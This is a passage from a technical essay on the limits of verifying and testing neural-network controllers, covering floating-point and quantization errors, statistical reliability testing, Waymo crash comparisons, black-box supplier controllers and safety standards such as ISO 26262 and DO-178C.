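| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 7 verified | 64 of 70 (91%) | 47 of 70 (67%) |
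| 5 not verified | 45 of 50 (90%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |

Verified controllers crashed in 9% of runs even with the reflective surfaces covered. With those surfaces uncovered, one verified controller crashed in all 10 runs and another in eight. The crashes happened because, when a laser beam bounces off a shiny surface, the scanner may detect no obstacle in that direction. The wall then appears to have a gap, and the sensor model did not include such gaps.

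Ivanov and colleagues describe verification as strongly correlated with safe behaviour when the surfaces were covered, but their figures don't support using it to choose between controllers, because the unverified ones did just as well. The training method was a much better guide. The researchers trained six controllers with each of two reinforcement-learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3. With the surfaces uncovered, the TD3 controllers were safe in 54 of 60 runs and the DDPG controllers in 22. The verification process did give some sign of this difference. Verisig had to divide the starting positions into smaller pieces for the two DDPG controllers it could verify, which suggested that they were more sensitive to their inputs. Both did badly in the uncovered hallway.

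Once the researchers knew about the missing rays, they could produce similar crashes in simulation by deleting five rays near the turn, but they still couldn't train a controller to handle the fault. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) later treated the reflections as adversarial noise in the scanner data. An engineer can add a fault like this to the model only after somebody has noticed or thought of it.

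### Arithmetic on the deployed computer

Most proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers usually work with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits, so it can't represent 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it to 2²⁴. This means 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, calculated from left to right, comes out as 0. Double precision, which keeps 53 digits, gives 1, and so does single precision if the computer does the subtraction first.

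The order matters because a network adds up thousands of products, and a graphics processor (GPU) adds many of them in parallel. The order can change with the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once. The same weights can therefore give slightly different outputs on two computers, and neither has to match the output of the function in the proof.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that these differences can invalidate a proof of local robustness. They darkened images until a verification tool could only just prove that no small change would alter the label. Then they searched for a small change that did alter it when the network ran on a real computer. They tested 64 images with each of five ways of running the network on ordinary and graphics processors, and found a counterexample in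 82 of the 320 cases. The fastest method of calculation, which also has the largest rounding errors, accounted for 32 of those.

These images were chosen to sit at the edge of a proof, so the result doesn't mean that a quarter of proofs are wrong in practice. An error of a millionth of a metre per second squared is harmless in a cruise control. Rounding matters more when a network chooses between options, as the ACAS Xu networks do, because a tiny change in two nearly equal scores can switch the advice from left to right.

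A malicious developer can make the difference as large as they like. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built sums like the one above into a network that reads handwritten digits, so that the result of the sum switched the network between normal and wrong answers. On one GPU, a modified network classified 98.11% of the test digits correctly when it processed ten at a time, but only 0.11% when it processed them one by one. All eight verification tools the researchers tested, including β-CROWN, a component of the contest-winning α,β-CROWN, failed to detect two of the hidden switches. One of the two never activated on any computer the researchers tried, but the other activated with just a change between single and double precision. A developer is unlikely to create such a network by accident, so this mainly matters when an integrator can't trust whoever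 supplied the weights.

Quantization causes larger differences, and it does so in ordinary products. To make a network smaller and faster, developers often store its weights with fewer digits. Take the three-neuron cruise controller, with at least 10 m to spare:

c = −0.5 max(0, r) + max(0, r − 8)

At a closing speed r of 15 m/s, the original network commands −0.5 m/s², so the car brakes. Three bits per weight allow seven evenly spaced values from −1 to 1. If the conversion rounds towards zero, the weight −0.5 becomes −1/3, and the command at 15 m/s becomes −5 + 7 = +2 m/s², so the car accelerates. With eight bits, which is more common, the same conversion gives −0.44 m/s², and the car brakes. In both cases the quantized network is a different function from the original, so a proof about the original doesn't automatically apply to it.

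### Commands that arrive late

The cruise-control proof also assumes that a new command arrives every 0.1 s. If one command arrives 0.1 s late, the car follows the previous command for 0.2 s and may enter a state outside the computed reachable set. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, the gap shrinks by 2 m during the delay.

Engineers therefore need the worst-case execution time, the longest that the program can ever take on its hardware. This is easier to estimate for neural networks because they do almost the same number of calculations for every input. The cruise-control network has about 1,800 parameters and needs about as many multiplications. A simple processor that does 10 million multiplications a second would finish in about 0.2 ms, which leaves plenty of room for error.

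A network with billions of parameters needs a GPU or similar accelerator, and its running time is much harder to bound. Thousands of calculations compete for the same memory, so the time each takes depends on what else the chip is running, including other programs. The chip may also slow down when it gets hot. Engineers would need a detailed model of how the chip schedules its work to calculate a firm limit, and manufacturers generally don't publish enough to build one. In practice, engineers run the program many times and add a margin to the longest time they measure. Because this limit comes from tests rather than a proof, a rare combination of delays could still exceed it.

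### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to add a margin to the proof. If the deployed network's command never differs from the model's by more than 0.001 m/s², an engineer can prove the requirement for every command within that distance. This makes the reachable set larger, and the 0.001 bound must also be proved. Jia and Rinard warn against guessing a margin, such as proving robustness to changes of 0.1 and claiming it for 0.09999, because the true error may exceed the margin.

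A firmer solution is to make the verification tool follow the deployed program exactly, with the same precision, rounding and order of additions. Szász and colleagues expect sound tools to need strong assumptions of this kind. The developer then has to keep the order of calculations fixed, which may rule out the fastest methods, and recheck the proof after changing the processor or the library.

Whole-number arithmetic makes the order of addition irrelevant, as long as the sums don't exceed the largest number the computer can store. The developer has to verify the quantized network itself, and coarse quantization can make the controller perform worse. For controllers with only a few inputs, Bak and Tran's method of rounding the inputs is an alternative. If the deployed computer always gives the same output for the same input, an engineer can record its outputs and use them in the proof, so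 rounding errors inside the network no longer matter.

Verified code generation deals with mistakes in translating the network into a program. CompCert, for example, is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as the source code specifies. It doesn't produce code for GPUs, and the programs it compiles usually run somewhat slower than those from the best ordinary compilers. It also preserves whatever the source code does, including rounding errors and any bad weights.

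## What testing and operating experience can show

Testing avoids many of the problems with models because it uses the real controller on the real computer. It also works on controllers that can be run but not inspected. The difficulty is the amount of testing needed to show that dangerous failures are rare enough.

### Why 10⁻⁹ per hour takes 3 billion hours

Suppose a controller fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ times per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without a dangerous failure is

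P(no failure) = e^(−λt)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, we can dismiss a rate of 0.01 per hour, because a controller that bad would have had only a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through. We can't dismiss a rate of 0.001 per hour, which gives a 37% chance. By convention, statisticians draw the line at 5%. Setting e^(−λt) to 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit on the rate:

λ = −ln(0.05)/t ≈ 3/t

A test of 1,000 failure-free hours supports a claim of at most 0.003 failures per hour. Showing that a device meets the airliner limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour takes 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 342,000 years for a single device or 342 years for a thousand devices running at once. If one failure occurs during a test of t hours, the lowest failure rate the test can support rises from about 3/t to about 4.7/t, so the tester needs almost 60% more hours to support the same claim.

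In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation for a system allowed to fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights, a requirement ten times stricter. The first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear when testing one copy of the system, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies. They add that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

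Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion with a different argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, a tester who started with no opinion about its failure rate should give it a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has a 50% chance of completing the next 1,000 and a 99% chance of completing a ten-hour flight, which leaves a 1% risk per flight that is a million times too high.

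Littlewood and Strigini point out that a requirement of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is reasonable for one of several critical systems on an aircraft, because it corresponds to about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. That fleet would fly about 100 million hours. Even if it flew them all without a failure, its operator could claim a failure rate no lower than 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and only when the aircraft were due for retirement.

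Systems that rarely have to act can be tested in less time. An emergency shutdown system that receives one demand a day can go through years of demands in an afternoon if each test is short. Butler and Finelli calculate that with tests lasting a tenth of a second, showing the level of reliability they consider takes 1.14 million years for a system with ten inputs per second, 32 years for one with an input every hour, and 16 months for one with an input every day. A flight controller has at least ten inputs per second, so it is at the million-year end of this range. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, but also recognises that showing ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes.

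Finding and fixing faults during the test improves the product, but with diminishing returns. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the remaining ones rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

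### Robotaxis reach the mileage RAND asked for

Road accidents are much more common than the failures allowed in an airliner, so statistics can show more about the safety of cars. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), from the US research institute RAND, gives the best-known figure, which RAND's Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated that year. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. That distance is 3 divided by the 2013 US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles.

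At the time, this seemed out of reach, because a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need over 12 years. But the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to *Safety Impact*, the web page where it publishes its crash record. EVwire reported that Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week that spring, so it must have passed 275 million within days.

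This doesn't mean that Waymo has passed RAND's test, which requires no deaths. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately and says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. The test is also hard to pass. A car exactly as safe as a human driver has only a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. The chance is 22% for a car twice as safe and about 75% for a car ten times as safe.

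### What the Waymo comparisons can settle

The statistical evidence is strong for less severe crashes, which are more frequent. The main peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), uses crash reports required by US law and mileage from Waymo's website. For comparison, it uses police records and traffic volumes for human drivers on the same types of road in the same areas.

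Over 56.7 million miles, Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes in all three categories tested: those with any reported injury, an airbag deployment, or a serious injury or death. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96% (95% confidence interval 87 to 99%). The researchers found no significant increase in any of the 11 crash types they examined.

Waymo has since applied the same method to almost five times as many miles. The expected and observed numbers in this table follow from its published percentages. The intervals allow only for chance variation in Waymo's own crashes:

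| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Death alone | about 3, at the national rate | not reported | – | – |

Neither chance nor differences in reporting can explain the first three rows. Waymo has to report even minor crashes, while human drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police. Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to allow for this, but even without that correction its cars' rate would be about three-quarters lower. It makes no such correction for serious-injury or airbag-deployment crashes, so those comparisons probably understate its cars' advantage slightly.

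Waymo did the analysis itself, which is an obvious reason for caution. In July 2026, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, published an outside check, *Rise of the machines*, which had not yet been peer reviewed. They read descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless or supervised automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. On this basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers.

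That judgement is subjective, but only a large error would change the conclusion. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the researchers counted 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 200. The difference would disappear only if the researchers had overlooked more than twice as many reportable crashes as they counted.

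Results for single cities are less certain. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is 90% fewer injury crashes. The two studies cover different years and kinds of crash, and use different benchmarks. Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be busier and more dangerous, while IIHS used the average for the whole urban area.

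A count of zero can be especially misleading. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where typical drivers would have had about 1.2. Typical drivers would also have had a 30% chance of having none over that distance. Waymo's zero in Los Angeles is convincing because typical drivers would have had about ten such crashes there.

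This is good evidence that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people than human drivers would have, but it falls far short of the aviation standard. At an average of 25 mph, 271 million miles is about 11 million hours. Even if the cars had had no serious crashes in that time, the upper limit on their rate of serious crashes would be about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, roughly 300 times the limit for an airliner.

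### When the software changes

The rule of 3/t assumes that the software running in future will be the same as the software tested. Waymo's totals combine all its releases since it began driverless operation. The company explains that dividing the miles by release would weaken the statistics, and that researchers commonly pool versions when they study other safety features, such as automatic braking. Pooling is suitable for measuring the fleet's record so far, but it provides little evidence about a new release.

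Suppose a new release is only as safe as a human driver. In its first week, it would cover 4 million miles and have about 0.8 serious crashes, compared with about 0.04 for the old software. The overall serious-crash rate since the start would still round to 0.01 per million miles, so nobody would notice the change from that figure.

A large fleet can test each software release separately for serious crashes, but probably not for deaths. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so 14 million miles without one would show that a release is better. At 4 million miles a week, this takes less than a month. The same test for deaths would take more than a year, and the software would probably have changed again by then. In both cases, the public is exposed to the release before the evidence is available. Waymo therefore describes its crash statistics as validation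 after the fact and decides whether a release is ready by other means, including simulation and a written safety case.

Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a repair can make the system. They think testing can give confidence in a repair only if the repaired software runs for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. With conventional software, an engineer can at least argue that a change to one module can't affect another. Retraining a network can change every weight, so the developer can't point to an unchanged part for which the old evidence still holds.

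Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how hard it can be to confirm a repair. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, about 1.5 a week. Waymo updated the software, but the district reported further cases. The company issued a recall in December, and more cases followed. In January 2026, the US National Transportation Safety Board opened an inquiry.

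At 1.5 violations a week, there is a 5% chance of two weeks without a violation even if an update changes nothing. It would therefore take at least two clean weeks to show any improvement, and 20 clean weeks, more than half a school year, to show that the update had removed 90% of the violations. Crash statistics would not help, because they include a car that illegally passes a school bus only if it hits something.

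### New places and shared causes

A system's failure rate depends on its environment. Littlewood and Strigini say that nobody knows how to convert a rate measured in one environment into a rate for another, because nobody can measure how demanding an environment is for software. Waymo's figures cover cities with hardly any snow, and its benchmarks leave out motorways. Even for human drivers, a record from one city is a poor guide to the next, since their serious crash rate is almost four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers. An insurer still has to decide how far that record justifies lower premiums in a city with icy roads.

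The formula also treats every hour as a separate trial, but cars with identical software don't fail independently if the same event affects them all. If a power cut has turned off every traffic light in a city on four days and no car caused an accident, we have only four trials of that event, however many millions of miles the fleet has driven. The 95% upper limit on the chance of an accident on the next such day is 53%.

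### Making rare failures frequent

Simulation can provide more miles, but most simulated miles are as uneventful as real ones. A better method, called importance sampling, simulates dangerous situations far more often than they occur in reality and then corrects the results for the difference.

Suppose that another car cuts in dangerously once in 100,000 miles, and that the controller crashes in one of 100 such cases. It therefore crashes once in 10 million miles, and ordinary simulation would take a billion miles to produce 100 crashes. If the engineer simulates only the cut-ins, 10,000 short runs produce about 100 crashes. Multiplying the crash rate per run by the natural frequency of cut-ins gives the rate per mile, to within about 20%. In general, each simulated failure counts with a weight of

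w = p(x)/q(x)

where p(x) is how likely the situation x is on the road and q(x) is how likely it is in the simulation.

Real traffic has too many kinds of dangerous situation to list by hand. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng and colleagues generated them automatically by training the simulated cars around the vehicle being tested to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments. They sped up training by leaving out moments that don't affect safety, and reported that their method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

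Some members of the same group later tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a physical track (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*). The system showed 6 of the 14 driving skills they checked for, and it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. They also found previously unknown dangerous situations. A few thousand ordinary miles would have been enough to refute any claim that a system this unsafe drives as well as a person, so accelerated testing is much more valuable for a system that rarely fails.

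A speed-up of 100,000 would reduce 3 billion hours to 30,000, which 100 computers could simulate in less than two weeks. But the result is only as accurate as the simulator. If drivers cut in three times as often as the engineer assumed, the real crash rate from cut-ins is three times the estimate. A situation missing from the simulator contributes nothing to the estimate, however dangerous it is. To claim a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the engineer would also have to show that all the missing situations together cause less than one failure in a billion hours, which simulation cannot show.

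### Searching for a failure

An engineer who only wants to know whether the controller can fail doesn't need natural frequencies. Falsification tools search for a failure directly. They give each simulated run a score that shows how close it came to violating the requirement. For the cruise control, the score could be the smallest margin at any time during the run:

score = minimum of (gap − 10 m − 1.4 s × speed)

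The tool varies the starting gap, the speeds and the lead car's braking, and keeps the changes that lower the score. A negative score means it has found a violation. The method needs only the controller's outputs, so it also works on a closed product, though the supplier may limit the number of runs.

The developer can replay any violation the tool finds, but a search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. If one in a million starting conditions leads to a crash, a tool that tries 10,000 at random has a 99% chance of missing them all. Random simulation missed collisions in the ACAS Xu study in much the same way. A guided search does better if the score falls gradually towards the failure, but a neural network can behave badly in a small region surrounded by good behaviour, and then the score doesn't fall as the search approaches that region.

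A search that finds no failures is evidence of safety only if the engineer can say what it covered. If the runs are a random sample of real conditions, the 3/t rule applies again, with the number of runs in place of hours. The engineer can also try to cover every condition by showing that the score can't change much between neighbouring runs. For example, the starting gap of the ARCH cruise control lies between 79 and 100 m. If changing the gap by 1 m changes the score by at most 2 m, the engineer can test a gap every 0.5 m, which takes 43 runs. Every untested gap is then within 0.25 m of a tested one, so their scores differ by at most 0.5 m. If every run scores above 0.5 m, all the gaps in the range are safe.

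This is a proof, and like other proofs it takes far more computation as the number of variables grows. Covering all six state variables as finely would take about 6 billion runs. If the lead car can also change its braking every second for five seconds, the number rises to about 10¹⁸. The engineer also has to justify the limit of 2 m, which depends on how sharply the network's output can change. Test results alone can't establish this limit, because the output might jump between two tested points.

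### Adding evidence from before the test

Developers usually know something about their controller before they test it. They may have proved something about a model of it, or built similar products that worked well. Bayesian statistics can combine this earlier evidence with the test results, but the answer depends on a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate and which nobody can fully justify. Littlewood, Strigini and other researchers at City, University of London therefore developed conservative Bayesian inference. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, and the method uses the most pessimistic prior distribution consistent with those beliefs.

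Suppose an assessor is willing to say, before the test, that the controller is free of dangerous faults with probability θ. The target is a failure rate of at most p. The worst case is that all the remaining probability, 1 − θ, sits just above p, because a controller that barely misses the target is the hardest bad controller to catch. After t hours without a failure, the probability that the controller meets the target is then at least

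θ / (θ + (1 − θ)e^(−pt))

With θ = 50%, reaching 95% confidence in p = 10⁻⁹ per hour takes 2.9 billion hours of testing, almost as long as without the earlier evidence. With θ = 90%, it takes about 750 million hours. The assessor can skip testing only if θ is already 95%. Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in 1993 with a less pessimistic method. A tester who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but can run only 1,000 hours of tests must believe before testing that the median is roughly a million hours.

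The method is more useful for modest targets. With θ = 90%, RAND's 275 million miles falls to about 69 million, which Waymo's fleet drives in about four months. An assessor can also use the method for updates. If the evidence gives 95% confidence in the old release, and there is a 90% chance that the new one is no worse, then confidence in the new one is at least 85% before any driving.

The hard part is defending θ, and a record of earlier successes gives only limited support. If a team's first ten products all turned out well, and the assessor had no other information, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of 11/12, or 92%, that the next one will too. This assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for a team's first neural network. It also assumes that somebody knows the earlier ten were good enough, which testing could not have shown for a target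 of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The assessor must also start with some confidence that the failure rate is below the target p. If the assessor is 90% sure only that the rate is at most p, the most pessimistic prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at p and the other 10% just above it. Controllers with these two failure rates are almost equally likely to pass the test, so the assessor's confidence stays at 90% however long the test runs without a failure.

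## When the controller belongs to a supplier and cannot be inspected

Evidence from before the test has to come from the controller's developer, and an integrator who buys a finished product may receive very little of it. Suppose a carmaker buys the cruise control as a sealed unit. Its engineers can enter a distance, speeds and settings and read the commanded acceleration, but the supplier treats everything else as a trade secret. *Sandboxing (AI-Based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Games* (Zhong, Cao and colleagues, 2022) describes ensuring the safety of a system with such a controller as "currently very challenging".

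### What each missing item costs the integrator

Each item that the supplier withholds removes a different piece of evidence:

| Missing item | What the integrator can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Source code or weights | Prove anything about the network, or calculate how fast its output can change |
| Training data | Check which situations the developer covered, or whether a second supplier's network learned from the same examples |
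| Requirements | Tell whether an odd command is a fault, or trace tests to what the controller should do |
| Test records | Count the supplier's testing as evidence, or see which failures it exposed |
| Change history | Work out which operating hours belong to the version now in the car |

Suppliers are sometimes unable to provide detailed requirements or training data. A developer who trained a network with a reward may never have written detailed requirements, and may have licensed the training data on terms that forbid sharing it.

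An integrator who receives only some of the items may still be unable to show that the controller is safe. Engineers who have the weights but not the requirements can compute every command but can't tell which ones are wrong. Test records without a change history may be for a version that the supplier has since replaced.

### How many queries a proof takes

The engineers can always query the controller by giving it an input and recording the output. Suppose they want to show that the command never exceeds a safe limit, which they can calculate from the same inputs. For any input x, they can compute the margin g(x), which is the limit minus the command. A violation is any x for which g(x) is negative. The cruise-control network in the ARCH competition, for example, has five inputs. If the engineers rescale each one to run from 0 to 1, the possible inputs form a unit cube with d = 5 dimensions.

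Without further information about the controller, no number of queries is enough to show that it is safe. After a million good answers, it could still misbehave at any input the engineers didn't try, because nothing limits how much its output can differ between nearby inputs. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (Malherbe and Vayatis, 2017) proves a general version of this for the search for a function's maximum. For any search method and any number of queries, there is a continuous function on which the method will almost certainly miss the maximum by an arbitrarily large amount. This holds even for methods that choose each query based on earlier answers. A digital controller has a finite number of possible inputs, but testing them all is still impractical, since five 16-bit numbers have 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, combinations.

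The missing information is a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast g can change, like the one that let 43 runs cover every starting gap. If no input changes by more than δ, g changes by at most Lδ. A query that returns a margin of ε then proves that there is no violation within ε/L of that point in any direction, which is a small cube with sides of 2ε/L. To fill the unit cube with such cubes, the engineers need about

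(L/2ε)^d queries

With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, each small cube has sides of 0.02, so the grid has 50 points along each dimension. The cruise control has five inputs, so its grid requires 3.1 × 10⁸ queries. A grid with d = 12, the number of state variables in the ARCH quadrotor, requires 2.4 × 10²⁰. At ten queries a second, querying a sealed unit would take a year for the first grid and almost 800 billion years for the second.

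Choosing the points more cleverly doesn't help in the worst case. If every query returns a margin of exactly 0.1, each one rules out violations only in a small cube around its point, and there could be a violation in any gap between the cubes. According to Malherbe and Vayatis, the worst-case error after n queries shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/d), where d is the number of inputs. Halving the error takes 32 times as many queries for five inputs and 4,096 times as many for twelve.

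Most controllers need fewer queries than the worst case. Where the margin is 2 instead of 0.1, a single query clears a cube with sides of 0.4, replacing 3.2 million grid points. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (2025) presents a method that adds queries where an attempted proof fails, which can take fewer queries than an even grid. Malherbe and Vayatis point out that the functions behind their worst case are almost constant except for a spike and have little practical interest, but a safety assessor has to worry about such spikes because they could be faults.

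All of this depends on knowing L. Engineers who have the weights can calculate an upper limit. In the three-neuron cruise controller, each neuron's output changes by at most 1 when its input changes by 1, and the output weights are −0.2, −0.5 and 1. The command therefore can't change by more than 0.2 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.7 for each unit change in the inputs. (The true figure is 0.7, so the limit is crude but safe.)

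Engineers without the weights can only query the controller at pairs of points and take the steepest slope they find. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) suggests this method for one of its constants and describes the result as a lower bound, but a proof needs an upper bound. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (2021) fits a statistical distribution to the sampled slopes to estimate the steepest slope that could occur. This is reasonable for a smooth system, but the fitted distribution does not account for a jump that the samples missed.

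Even when L is known, testing on a grid becomes infeasible if the controller has memory. A controller that remembers its last ten readings may respond differently to the same reading depending on the earlier ones. It effectively has 50 inputs, and the grid grows to 50⁵⁰, or about 10⁸⁵, points. If the controller also contains a clock, queries made today cannot show what it will do next month. For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars that passed official emissions tests because their engine software recognised the tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. Theorists have also shown that someone who trains a network can tamper with it in ways that no practical test will detect.

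### What random samples can promise

The engineers can do without L if they accept a guarantee about probability. They choose a distribution of starting gaps, speeds and lead-car braking that represents normal use, draw N cases from it at random, run the car and controller together in each, and record the smallest margin. Suppose that it is 4 m. Some possible runs may be worse, but they are probably rare. For more than 1 in 1,000 of all possible runs to have a margin below 4 m, all N runs must have missed the worst 1 in 1,000. The probability of that is

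0.999^N

which falls to one in a million at N = 13,809. After that many runs, the engineers can therefore say with 99.9999% confidence that at most 1 in 1,000 future runs will have a margin below 4 m.

This is the simplest case of the scenario approach. The full method also works when the engineers use the samples to fit something more complicated than a single number, though it then needs more runs. If the fit is a convex optimisation problem with k adjustable numbers, it is enough to have

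N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + k)

where ε is now the share of future runs that may break the promise and β is the accepted chance that the promise is wrong. With ten adjustable numbers, the same confidence and the same 1 in 1,000 take about 48,000 runs.

Neither formula depends on the number of inputs, so 13,809 runs are enough for five inputs or five hundred. The result also holds for a controller with internal memory, provided every run starts the way a real trip does. But it guarantees nothing about particular cases. The 1 in 1,000 trips that may fail could all involve motorcycles at night. The guarantee also applies only to the distribution the engineers sampled. As in the 3/t rule, the number of runs grows in proportion to 1/ε, so a claim of one in a billion would take almost 14 billion runs.

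Conformal prediction gives a similar but weaker guarantee from fewer runs. The engineers could write a simple model of the supplier's controller and record, in each of 999 random runs, the largest difference between the model's commands and the real ones. If the largest of these 999 differences is 0.3 m/s², the chance that a new run's largest difference exceeds it is at most 1 in 1,000, because the new run is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000 runs.

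That figure is an average over all the sets of 999 runs that the engineers might have drawn. There is a 37% chance that they drew a set for which the true rate is above 1 in 1,000. The scenario approach's 12,810 additional runs reduce that chance to one in a million. Both methods require new runs to come from the same source as the old ones, so the engineers have to start again whenever the supplier updates the controller.

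Some researchers have tried to use samples to draw conclusions about every starting state. They look for a barrier certificate, a function of the state that is low at the start, high in the unsafe states, and doesn't tend to rise as the system moves. *Data-driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021) fits such a function to data from an unknown system and derives a lower limit on the probability that the system stays safe, with a stated confidence. To cover the states between the samples, the method again needs a Lipschitz constant. In *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates*, that constant can depend on the certificate, which itself depends on the constant, so the procedure starts with a guess and raises it until it finds a solution or runs out of attempts.

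According to *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025), guarantees this strong are generally infeasible for a black-box system when such constants are unknown. Its title names a more modest goal, safety over one step. If each 0.1 s step carries a risk of 0.1%, the risk over the 50 steps of the cruise-control requirement could add up to 5%. The risk could be higher if the car drifts into states that were rare in the samples.

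### Bought-in software under existing standards

The main safety standards already have rules for software that integrators buy from suppliers, a practice much older than trained controllers. Under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, a supplier may develop a component as a "safety element out of context", which means without knowing which car it is for. The supplier assumes certain safety requirements and operating conditions, develops the component to meet them, and gives the integrator a list of these assumptions. The integrator then checks that the car satisfies each one.

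For a conventional sensor, the supplier's list of assumptions might include the supply voltage and the mounting position. For a trained network, the supplier can't be sure the list is complete, because some assumptions are implicit in the training data. If every training image came from a camera about 1.4 m above the road, the network may depend on that height without anyone knowing. An integrator who mounts the camera on a tall van could then satisfy every item on the list and still use the network in conditions it was not trained for. Each remote update may also change these hidden assumptions while the written list stays the same.

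In aviation, DO-178C covers previously developed software. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes how to reuse software that the agency approved under earlier versions of the standard. The applicant first examines the software's usage history and plans how to resolve any problem that could affect safety in the new aircraft. If the software level is too low for its new role, the applicant has to upgrade the development baseline, including the processes. Any modification requires a change impact analysis to establish what it affects and what the developer has to verify again. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* follows the FAA's version as far as practicable.

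A controller that nobody can inspect doesn't fit these rules, because the FAA expects applicants to make the development records available on request. Frequent retraining doesn't fit them either, because a change impact analysis saves little work when retraining changes every weight.

DO-178C also allows service history to replace some of the missing evidence. *Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience in Airborne Systems* (Mutuel, Bayle and Aime, 2016), a study by the avionics company Thales for the FAA, explains why applicants rarely use this option. The standard doesn't quantify its criteria, so the applicant and the authority agree on them case by case. When Mutuel and colleagues turned the existing guidance into decision diagrams, most paths led to the conclusion that the service history was of no use. They saw limited potential for using it, and only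 for Level D software. RTCA (2024), the organisation that publishes DO-178C, also lists service history and off-the-shelf software among the topics on which developers needed more guidance.

Mutuel and colleagues reproduce figures from European guidelines for air navigation software. An applicant can't use service history at the most critical level, and at the next level needs a year (8,760 hours) of operation without a failure. By the 3/t rule, a year without a failure supports a claim of at most 3 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, which would be far too many for a car's brakes.

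IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, lets an integrator accept a component as proven in use if its record covers the same configuration, in similar conditions, over a long enough time. At the second-highest integrity level, SIL 3, a component in continuous use must fail dangerously less than once in 10 million hours, and showing this takes about 30 million failure-free hours. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, would need about eight years to reach that total. If the supplier updates the controller every month, each version accumulates only 300,000 hours. The integrator could refuse the updates to preserve the record, but the cars would then keep the faults that the updates fix.

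### Two braking systems in one car

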